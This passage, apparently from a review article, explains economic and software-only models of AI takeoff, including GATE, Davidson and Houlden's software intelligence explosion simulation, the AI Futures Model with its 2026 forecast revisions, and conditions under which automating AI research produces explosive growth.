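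| Steepness of chip adjustment costs ($\chi$) | 4 | 3 to 5 |

Potlogea and Ho thought the default growth was "far too aggressive to be plausible", and the team added three optional settings to restrain it.

- **Research spillovers.** Companies invest too little in research when competitors share the benefits. With a "wedge" of 10, the planner counts only a tenth of each research dollar.
- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner does not know whether AI will ever automate everything. A planner might start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it never stops. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the last two chances become 60% and 40%.
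- **No job changes.** Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

The wedge alone barely changes investment in 2025, partly because lambda is low. At a lambda of 0.14, counting only a tenth of research spending reduces the progress it appears to produce by just 28%. Adding a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks lowers first-year AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three settings on, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century. Growth still exceeds 30% a year around full automation.

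None of these runs covers the case where automation actually stops early. When the planner is uncertain, the true limit is always the highest one it considers, so uncertainty delays investment and the outcome never justifies the delay.

### The first two years

Actual investment has been far below the planner's. Epoch AI estimated that the major AI companies spent around $200 billion in 2024. Even if that had quadrupled by 2026, it would be less than 1% of world output.

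World output grew at close to its usual 3% in 2025, and in February 2026 Epoch AI described AI's economic impact as "muted". Growth would have to rise more than sevenfold to reach the 2027 figure. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites GATE among the benchmarks for its extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. In GATE's default run, most of that increase would come in a single year.

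The supply of chips has grown much faster than output. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled in computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip on which GATE bases its starting hardware efficiency. At full speed, the chips shipped in the third quarter could perform about 6 × 10²⁸ operations a year. The estimates behind GATE's starting point put the entire world's capacity at only 1 to 3 × 10²⁹. One supplier's shipments in one quarter don't show how fast the whole stock is growing, but they suggest that GATE's adjustment costs may be too steep.

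Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional forecasts and warns that investment in the first years can differ greatly from actual investment, because the model's planner starts from the best plan rather than from current behaviour. The mismatch is therefore not a failed prediction in the ordinary sense. But it makes the model's dates hard to use, since later growth depends on early investment, and actual investment has been perhaps a thirtieth of what the model projects.

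### Objections and the developers' answers

Economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), put the chance of 23% world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Growth that fast would require large gains across the whole economy, including mining by hand, cleaning and housing. Potlogea and Ho also consider it extremely unlikely. They suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less than the planner, including possible regulation, taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of robots, and conformism, but cannot say which matters most.

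They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This is a weak inference, since investors may be responding to real obstacles that GATE leaves out. An economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI also pointed out that AI research can harm other people, for example by creating a risk of losing control of weapons. Companies that ignore those harms may invest too much.

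One objection to GATE is that it places all tasks on a single line, without distinguishing writing a report from repairing a roof, which needs a robot. Benzell and Fradkin see little justification for the curve that links compute to automation. They also object that every pair of tasks has the same elasticity of substitution, even trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Automating a task may also add little to output. For example, software now produces most of the transcript of their podcast, but without it they would probably not have a transcript.

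The reviewer for Epoch AI thought that a constant $\rho$ was a serious limitation, because AI that helps experienced workers today might replace or supervise them later. The developers' main answer is that even much stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration. This addresses doubts about the value of $\rho$, but not the doubt that one number can describe every task.

GATE also has no delay in adoption. The planner can use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it and there is enough compute to make it worthwhile. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *On Not Feeling the AGI* that by ignoring regulatory, legal and social frictions, Epoch AI left out what matters most if there is no takeoff. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE leaves out slow adoption, but worry that if they keep adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable, they will only get the answer they wanted.

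A commenter on *On Not Feeling the AGI* objected that GATE has only one consumer good. In reality, when food or computing gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and overall growth comes to depend on the goods that improve slowly. Another commenter replied that fast growth requires only enough progress in the slowest sectors, not equal progress everywhere.

Other omissions make GATE's projections too conservative. GATE holds general productivity constant, so AI in the model never discovers a better drug or manufacturing process. It omits such discoveries partly because including them could make consumption infinite at a finite date, which would leave the planner with no well-defined plan to choose.

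AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought its most aggressive preset was much slower than his median forecast. He objected that the model does not count compute for research experiments and in effect ignores superhuman AI. The second problem arises because the model's line of tasks ends at what people can do. Once AI can do all of those tasks, more training has no value, so the planner stops training.

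Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence in fast growth. But errors in opposite directions may not cancel out, and GATE's omission of AI researchers matters especially for takeoff speed. Because research in GATE depends on spending, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew absurdly fast, such as by 1,000% a year. GATE therefore cannot represent a software intelligence explosion in which AI improves rapidly while the rest of the economy barely changes.

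## Software-only models, in which AI improves itself on a fixed stock of chips

New software can run on existing chips immediately, so software-only models estimate how far AI could improve itself before the supply of chips has time to change. If software alone can produce a fast takeoff, a shortage of chip factories won't prevent one.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI can do all AI research, a company could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would become much faster than it is today, but it would keep accelerating only if the growing AI workforce outweighed diminishing returns. They compared past software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and found that software had probably improved faster. In image recognition, for example, the compute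 needed to run a system of fixed quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. This pattern corresponds to an $r$ above 1 in the idea production function, in which case AI could become dramatically more capable within months on the same chips.

They discuss two main obstacles: fixed compute limits the number of experiments, and each new AI system may take months to train. They respond that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for both experiments and training runs. They expect these obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating. They also point out that most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips or training compute, and that rapid software progress would soon make any threshold based on these outdated.

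### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden turned this argument into a simulation. It starts when AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that from then on, compute stays constant, nobody pauses the work for safety checks, and each doubling of effective compute improves AI as much as it has in recent years.

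The company now has 900 times as much research labour, but this makes progress only about 15 times faster. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and experiment compute each account for half of research input, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only $30^{0.5 \times 0.6}$, or 2.8, because lambda is 0.6.

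They compared this figure with several others. Three of those figures, the one based on interviews and the two for superhuman AI, came from the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Survey of five AI researchers, asked for the total effect | 10 times |
| Same survey, asked about each source of speed-up separately | 28 times |
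| *AI 2027* interviews about working with a tenth of the compute | 21 times |
| Formula above | 15 times |
| *AI 2027* estimate for a superhuman coder | 5 times |
| *AI 2027* estimate for a superhuman researcher | 417 times |

The last two rows describe AI that is somewhat less capable than the AI in the simulation and AI that is much more capable. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8 times. They chose a median below most of the estimates in the table because earlier, weaker AI would already have found some of the easier improvements. The range is based on a few people's guesses about a situation none of them has experienced.

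### From one doubling to the next

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shorten that to six to include improvements made after the main training run, and then halve it because they count gains in ability as if they were extra researchers. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

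Each later doubling takes $2^{p(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the one before. The parameter $p$ is lambda multiplied by labour's share of research input, with a median of 0.3 and a range of 0.15 to 0.6. The estimate of $r$ starts from a measurement of 1.4 in computer vision and, after several adjustments, has a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. These estimates give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

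At the median values, progress accelerates only slightly, with the second doubling taking 3% less time than the first. The acceleration also ends early, because $r$ falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. It starts at 1.2, and progress begins to slow once it falls below 1, a sixth of the way to the limit. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, this happens before software has improved by two orders of magnitude.

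### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to this limit by using human learning as a halfway point. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. If training the first AI that can do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, that AI learns four orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. They allowed for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

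They then estimated how much better than human learning the best possible software could be.

| Improvement on human learning | Assumed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
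| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Sharing thoughts directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure "extremely high" and reduced it to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the distance to human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so this leaves room for 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

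The largest gain in the table comes from the Chinchilla study of language models, which found that a model should learn from about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. By the Chinchilla rule, a much smaller brain that learned for much longer could do as well with four to five orders of magnitude less computation. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode, research fellow James Tillman doubts this estimate, which implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the rule may not apply to brains. Without this gain, the others in the table still total three to nine orders of magnitude, before any allowance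 for overlap.

The historical record is a more general reason for doubt. Davidson and Houlden cite a gain of two orders of magnitude in three years for matching GPT-2, and they know of no much bigger measured gain over any period. Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics they cite, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last more than one order of magnitude.

The assumption that $r$ falls steadily is also a guess. Returns could worsen long before software nears its limit, perhaps because further improvements need enormous experiments, or returns could hold up until software is within an order of magnitude of that limit.

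### The chance of several years' progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with random draws of the four inputs. They report results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate, and they attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute. With the stock of chips fixed, three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

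For comparison, the last column of the table gives the probabilities if software progress kept its initial pace throughout. Three years of progress in one year would then need an initial speed-up of at least 6, and ten years of progress would need at least 20.

| Progress at the recent rate | Time it takes | Probability in the simulation | Probability at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | Up to 1 year | 57% | 60% |
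| 10 years or more | Up to 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | Up to 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | Up to 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same in both columns because runs that accelerate roughly offset runs that slow down or reach the limit. The guesses about the initial speed-up are therefore enough to produce the paper's main result, a probability of about 60% for three years of progress within one year and about 20% for ten years of progress. Acceleration matters much more for the four-month results. The limits matter mostly for the larger jumps, since three years of progress covers only three orders of magnitude, half the shortest distance to the limit considered.

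Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and here it would start from AI that already matches top human researchers. Six years of progress would multiply effective compute by a million. Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's estimate that this might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast.

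Two variants of the model gave similar chances of three years' progress in one year. The first included the time it takes to retrain AI, which changed the probabilities by only one or two percentage points. In the second, AI's contribution to research grows over five years instead of arriving all at once. The chance of three years' progress in one year was 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. This variant starts with less advanced software, so Davidson and Houlden gave it a higher median $r$ (1.7) and three more orders of magnitude of room for improvement.

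They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years and might be more than ten times as fast. They rule out progress 30 times as fast unless AI discovers a fundamentally new approach, because that would require software to improve by about 30 orders of magnitude.

### A formula for the duration

Without a limit on software, a short formula gives the length of a takeoff. The growth rate of software is proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$, where $S$ is the level of software. Write $\phi$ (phi) for $\lambda-\beta$, $g_0$ for the growth rate just after the initial speed-up, and set $S$ to 1 at that moment. Then

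$$\frac{dS}{dt} = g_0 S^{1+\phi}$$

Collecting the terms in $S$ on one side and integrating from 1 to $M$ gives the time software takes to improve by a factor of $M$:

$$t = \frac{1-M^{-\phi}}{\phi\, g_0}$$

If $\phi$ is zero, growth is exponential and the formula becomes $t = \ln M / g_0$.

For example, suppose software efficiency triples every year before AI takes over the research. That is a growth rate of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, and at this pace a thousandfold improvement takes 6.3 years. An initial speed-up of 5 raises $g_0$ to 5.49. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = 1.2$, $\beta$ is 0.417 and $\phi$ is 0.083, so

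$$t = \frac{1-1000^{-0.083}}{0.083 \times 5.49} \approx 0.96 \text{ years}$$

With $r = 0.8$, $\phi$ is −0.125 and the answer is 2.0 years.

| Returns to research (r) | First thousandfold improvement | Next thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 years | About 350 years |
| 0.8 | 2.0 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.0 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.96 years | 0.54 years |
| 2.0 | 0.60 years | 0.11 years |

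Whether $r$ is a little above or a little below 1 changes the time needed for the first thousandfold improvement by only a factor of two, but changes the time needed for the next by almost a factor of nine.

Doubling the initial speed-up halves every duration in the table, so Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 32 changes each duration by a factor of 16. A smaller lambda brings the two cases closer together. If lambda is replaced with Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.3 for $p$, the first thousandfold improvement takes 1.1 years at an $r$ of 1.2 and 1.6 years at an $r$ of 0.8.

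### The AI Futures Model

The formula starts when AI already does all AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts earlier, with today's partly automated research, and follows the leading AI company through three stages:

1. **Coding.** This stage ends with an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.
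2. **Research taste.** This stage ends with a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which makes the human researchers unnecessary too.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI goes on to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and then reaches superintelligence. The model defines this as a lead over the best humans twice as large as their own lead over the median professional.

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It matters because compute limits the number of experiments. Once AI writes all the code, faster coding helps less and less, but better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model multiplies the two together:

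$$\dot{S} = T X S^{1-\beta}$$

$X$ is the rate at which the company runs experiments, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. $T$ is the average taste of its researchers. AI replaces the people with the worst taste first, so $T$ rises slowly until everyone relies on the AI's judgement, then faster.

AI's taste improves in proportion to effective compute raised to a power $m$. If compute and the rate of experiments stay constant, the growth rate of software is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. This is the same equation as before, with $m$ in place of $\lambda$, so improvements in taste can sustain an acceleration by themselves only if $m$ is greater than $\beta$. With lead developer Eli Lifland's median values of 0.248 for $m$ and 0.315 for $\beta$, the ratio $m/\beta$ is 0.79, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in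 38% of simulations. In the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before.

The evidence on research taste is thin. The developers estimated how fast AI's taste improves from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. They also assumed that the top one in a thousand researchers gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. The model extends this scale well beyond the human range, where there are no data to check it against. At nine standard deviations above the human median, it implies about 45 times the median value, before allowing for any limit on taste.

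### Growing compute that AI does not influence

In the AI Futures Model, compute grows along a preset path. AI progress does not change this path, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The model therefore falls between software-only and economy-wide models.

A takeoff can continue after the software loop weakens because the company keeps getting more chips. Superintelligence came within five years of the Automated Coder in half of the December 2025 simulations with Lifland's settings, even though improving taste sustained an acceleration in only 38% of them.

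The start date also matters, because the preset growth in compute slows over time. In tests of the December version, two changes to the inputs each delayed the Automated Coder to about 2040. In both cases, superintelligence took just over four more years, compared with 2.7 years from an earlier start.

The preset path becomes less believable the longer a takeoff lasts, since AI would have more time to improve chip production. Mainly for this reason, Lifland raised his probability of a takeoff shorter than three years from the model's 43% to 60%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Brendan Halstead randomly gave each simulation a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, because he thinks that including AI's effect on chip production would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". He also expected more investment in AI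 than the compute path assumes, because the developers had not updated it since December 2025.

The same update added a simulation of the leading AI system's training run. New algorithms now improve the AI only after training, which makes takeoff somewhat slower.

### Forecasts and the November 2026 revision

The first version of the model predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. One input sets how much easier or harder each doubling of this length is than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this input could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049, and offers an alternative model with 8 parameters instead of 33.

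In August 2026, the developers added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the second method starts from estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers. He estimated that AI had made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimated date for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

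Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, he had combined the full model's three methods, made a small adjustment of his own, and arrived at a median of November 2027. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

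They kept the model and selected the simulations that matched the new figure, which give a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The median is later if the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Several simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They see a 35% to 65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of that year.

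These dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate for one company. Selecting the matching simulations also assumes that the model's structure was right and only its inputs were wrong. The authors considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

METR's estimate also makes the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for full automation look too low. If half of progress comes from software and compute growth has not sped up, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means software is improving about 2.4 times as fast as before, which is already above the bottom of that range.

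The estimate is weaker evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had expected, and that extra research effort may improve AI a little more than he had thought. But Anthropic's training compute was still growing during this period, and experiment compute could become a bottleneck. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, though he thinks it "could still go either way". His toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that the software loop accelerates.

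In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in experiment compute probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. He also objects that METR measured progress in AI research, while the AI Futures Model treats the step from AI research to all other cognitive work as one more research milestone. People who expect slower progress often dispute this step, because AI may need data from other fields that it cannot collect quickly. The model's developers describe its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough, so its dates for superintelligence are less reliable than its dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

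## One condition that covers software, hardware and output

A software loop that dies out on a fixed stock of chips might still contribute to an acceleration if AI also improves the chips and raises the output that pays for them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues show that growth is explosive if the sum of four terms is greater than 1. The terms cover software research, hardware research, the production of goods and services, and research on all other technology. The software-only test is the same sum with all but the software term set to zero.

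### From one research sector to two

The condition is based on how much additional AI labour a 1% increase in AI labour produces. AI labour here means the effective compute that runs AI workers, written $E$.

Suppose the stock of chips is fixed, AI does a share $f_S$ of software research tasks, and a fixed number of people, $L$, do the rest. Research effort is $L^{1-f_S}E^{f_S}$, where $E$ is AI labour, so 1% more AI labour raises effort by $f_S$ percent. If effort stays at the higher level, software eventually becomes $r_S$ percent better for each percent of extra effort, where $r_S$ is the returns to software research. Software therefore improves by $f_S r_S$ percent, and the same chips can run $f_S r_S$ percent more AI workers, who raise research effort again.

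Suppose AI does half the tasks and $r_S$ is 1. The first 1% of extra AI labour leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, if each round is $F$ times the size of the one before, the total is $1/(1-F)$ times the first round. This total is finite only when $F$ is less than 1. When $F$ is greater than 1, the rounds get larger and growth keeps accelerating.

Hardware research works in the same way. It raises the number of operations a dollar buys, and its contribution to each round is $f_H r_H$. Percentage gains in software and hardware add up because both multiply effective compute. With spending fixed, the condition for both sectors together is

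$$f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1$$

The software and hardware feedback loops can accelerate together even if each would die out alone. If AI does all software research and $r_S$ is 0.7, the software term is 0.7. If AI does a tenth of hardware research and $r_H$ is 5, the hardware term is 0.5. Each term is below the threshold of 1, but their sum is 1.2. The terms are added because better software provides more AI workers for chip research, and better chips provide more AI workers for software research.

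### Adding economic output

Spending on chips also responds to AI, since a richer economy can buy more of them. Output depends on general productivity $A$, ordinary capital $K$, people and AI labour:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha}\left(L^{1-f_Y}E^{f_Y}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, and $1-\alpha$ is labour's share. If labour's share is 0.6, 1% more AI labour directly raises output by $0.6 f_Y$ percent. The extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again. Once capital has grown in proportion to output, the total gain is $1/0.6$ times the direct gain, or $f_Y$ percent.

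AI can also raise general productivity by helping to discover better drugs, materials and manufacturing methods. Extra AI labour of 1% eventually improves productivity by $f_A r_A$ percent, and the response of capital again enlarges the effect on output by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$. If chip spending grows as fast as output, the full condition is

$$f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + \frac{f_A r_A}{1-\alpha} > 1$$

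The table explains each term and gives the values that Davidson and colleagues use.

| Term | What it measures | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| $f_Y$ | Automation of goods and services, which raises output and pays for chips | No returns to estimate |
| $f_S r_S$ | Automation of software research, multiplied by its returns | $r_S$ about 1 |
| $f_H r_H$ | Automation of hardware research, multiplied by its returns | $r_H$ about 5 |
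| $f_A r_A/(1-\alpha)$ | Automation of other research, multiplied by its returns and by the response of capital | $r_A$ about 0.32, labour share 0.6 |

When $f_Y$, $f_H$ and $f_A$ are all zero, the condition reduces to $f_S r_S > 1$. If AI does all software research, $f_S$ is 1 and it becomes $r_S > 1$, the test Davidson and Houlden use in their software-only model.

The condition also explains why growth levels off at a constant rate at the end of a run in GATE. By then AI does every task, so $f_Y$ is 1, but software and chips have reached their ceilings and general productivity never changes, so the sum is exactly 1. The Full Takeoff Model has the software, hardware and output terms but not the one for general productivity, which follows a preset path in that model.

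The condition omits several quantities that matter a great deal in other models, including the fraction of output spent on chips, the initial number of chips, and lambda (except through its effect on the returns to research). These quantities affect how fast growth accelerates but not whether it eventually does. In their plain-language summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues emphasise that labour's share of income, the returns to research and the automation shares are all observable.

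### How much automation is enough

These values determine the thresholds because they set how much automating 1% of the tasks in a sector adds to the sum: 0.01 for software research, 0.05 for hardware research, 0.01 for goods and services, and about 0.005 for other research.

| Where AI does the tasks | Increase in the sum from 1% automation | Automation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every sector equally | 0.075 | 13% |
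| Software and hardware research | 0.06 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 0.05 | 20% |
| Software research only | 0.01 | About 100% |

Software-only models focus on full automation because, as the last row shows, even AI that does all software research only just reaches the threshold when $r_S$ is about 1.

The 13% threshold is low mostly because of hardware, which accounts for two-thirds of the sum when AI does the same share of tasks everywhere. An $r_H$ of 5 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort has made chips 32 times as cost-effective, while the same doubling improves general productivity by only about 25%. If $r_H$ were 2.5, the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13% to 20%. If chips reached their physical limits and hardware research no longer improved them, the threshold would be about 40%.

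Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In the condition above, the ratio is five, or about nine if hardware research is compared with research on other technology instead.

Below the threshold, automation amplifies growth from other sources, such as an expanding human workforce, and the amplification increases steeply near the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks covers most of the distance to explosive growth, but Davidson and colleagues calculate that it would only double the long-run growth rate of output. With 5% automation everywhere, all the rounds together are 1.6 times as large as the first. At 12% they are about ten times as large, and at just over 13% their total is no longer finite.

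All these thresholds assume a Cobb–Douglas function, which the simplified version of the Full Takeoff Model also uses. This function leaves out bottlenecks from the tasks humans still do, so the 13% threshold applies to an economy without such bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important but find that AI can overcome them if it automates new tasks fast enough.

### When AI does all software research and little else

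AI companies have the data, the skills and the incentive to automate their own research first. A natural case to consider is therefore one in which AI does all software research but only 5% of tasks in each of the other sectors. The contributions from outside software research are:

- goods and services: 0.05
- hardware research: 0.05 × 5 = 0.25
- other research: 0.05 × 0.32 / 0.6 = 0.03

Together they add 0.33 to the software term, and three-quarters of this comes from hardware research.

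| Returns to software research ($r_S$) | Sum with software alone | Sum with 5% automation elsewhere | Automation needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 8.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 4.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | Any amount above zero |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.83 | None |

With an $r_S$ of 0.7, software progress would slow down on a fixed stock of chips, but automating 5% of the tasks outside software research is just enough to reach explosive growth. With an $r_S$ of 1.5, software progress alone is enough. The rest of the economy therefore matters most when $r_S is close to 1 or somewhat below it, where many estimates lie. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the returns to improving AI's efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If the true value is 0.45, AI would have to do more than 8% of the tasks outside software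 research for growth to become explosive.

Tadepalli's model holds physical compute fixed, which is reasonable for a takeoff that lasts months, but over several years the hardware term could decide the outcome.

### From the condition to dates

The condition doesn't specify how long an explosion takes, so Davidson and colleagues also ran simulations calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. The table gives the time from automation to the mathematical singularity.

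| Automation | Sum | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 |
| 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 |

Software has been improving much faster than chips or general productivity, so a loop that runs mainly through software goes from a modest advantage to very fast growth sooner than one that depends mainly on slower sectors. This is why the case with the largest sum is not the fastest.

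The most important assumption behind these dates is that software, hardware and output start at their recent growth rates, and automation changes only how those rates develop afterwards. In Davidson and Houlden's software-only model, by contrast, software progress becomes about eight times as fast on the day AI takes over the research. This difference is why the simulation with more feedback loops can give a longer takeoff than the one with a single loop.

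In equations of this kind, if human research effort is constant, multiplying every initial growth rate by some number divides the time to the singularity by roughly the same number. An eightfold jump in the growth rates of software, hardware and output would cut six years to nine months. A jump in software alone would shorten the time less, because hardware and output would still grow slowly at first. A company that suddenly had hundreds of times as much research labour would probably see some jump, so six years is a conservative estimate in this respect.

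But the recent trends may be too fast to use as a starting point. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling each year, while the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Software has improved quickly partly because of this expansion. If hiring and chip purchases slowed before AI could make up for the slowdown, software progress would slow too.

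A short calculation shows how software responds in the first years. Let $g_S$ be the growth rate of software and $g_P$ the growth rate of the physical compute that runs AI researchers. When AI does all software research, the idea production function gives

$$\frac{\dot{g}_S}{g_S} = \lambda\left[g_P - \left(\frac{1}{r_S}-1\right)g_S\right]$$

The left side is the proportional change in the growth rate. Suppose software triples each year ($g_S = 1.10$), physical compute grows by 35% a year ($g_P = 0.30$), and $\lambda = 0.6$.

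| Returns to software research ($r_S$) | Initial change in software's growth rate, per year |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | −10% |
| 1.0 | +18% |
| 1.5 | +40% |

With an $r_S$ of 1, software alone would keep growing at a steady rate, and all the acceleration comes from more and better chips. With an $r_S$ of 0.7, the full condition gives a sum of 1.03, so growth eventually explodes, but software progress slows at first, and someone watching AI progress in those years would see the software feedback loop dying out. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that an economy just over the threshold may take many decades to reach the singularity.

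Software progress can also speed up when the economy has not passed the threshold. The stock of AI chips has recently been doubling every seven months, which is a $g_P$ of 1.19. At that pace, software progress would speed up by more than 40% a year even with an $r_S$ of 0.7. But chip spending cannot grow faster than output forever, and the condition applies to what happens once the two grow at the same rate.

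The simulations also hold the automation shares constant after the first day. AI that had already improved a thousandfold would probably do more than 5% of the tasks in chip design or medicine, which would bring the singularity closer. But the six-year calculation leaves out the bottlenecks that Davidson and colleagues think are important.

Ord explains why the equations might stop describing the world before the calculated date. He shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each round of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If each round takes some fixed minimum time, growth can be extremely fast but never infinite, however large the improvement per round. A loop that includes building chip factories clearly has such a minimum. The six-year figure is therefore better as a measure of how strong the loops are than as a forecast of when any particular level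 of AI will arrive.

### Separate routes for training, experiment and inference compute

In the condition above, more effective compute means more AI workers. But a company can also use new chips to train a better AI or to test more research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues at the Elasticity Institute extend the framework to model each use separately. They also include data, which a growing economy produces more of.

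Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

| Symbol | A 1% increase in | Changes by this percentage |
|---|---|---|
| $q_S$ | Software efficiency | AI capabilities |
| $q_T$ | Training compute | AI capabilities |
| $q_D$ | Data | AI capabilities |
| $s_Q$ | AI capabilities | Pace of software improvement |
| $s_E$ | Experiment compute | Pace of software improvement |
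| $s_I$ | Inference compute for research | Pace of software improvement |
| $y$ | AI capabilities | Economic output |

With $\beta$ again measuring how quickly ideas run out, progress accelerates without outside help if

$$\frac{s_Q q_S}{\beta} + y\,(q_T+q_D) + \frac{y\,q_S\,(s_E+s_I)}{\beta} > 1$$

The first term is the software loop. The second is the investment loop, which here funds training compute and data. In the third, output funds experiments and running AI researchers, which both speed up software research. If better AI does not raise output, $y$ is zero and only the software loop remains.

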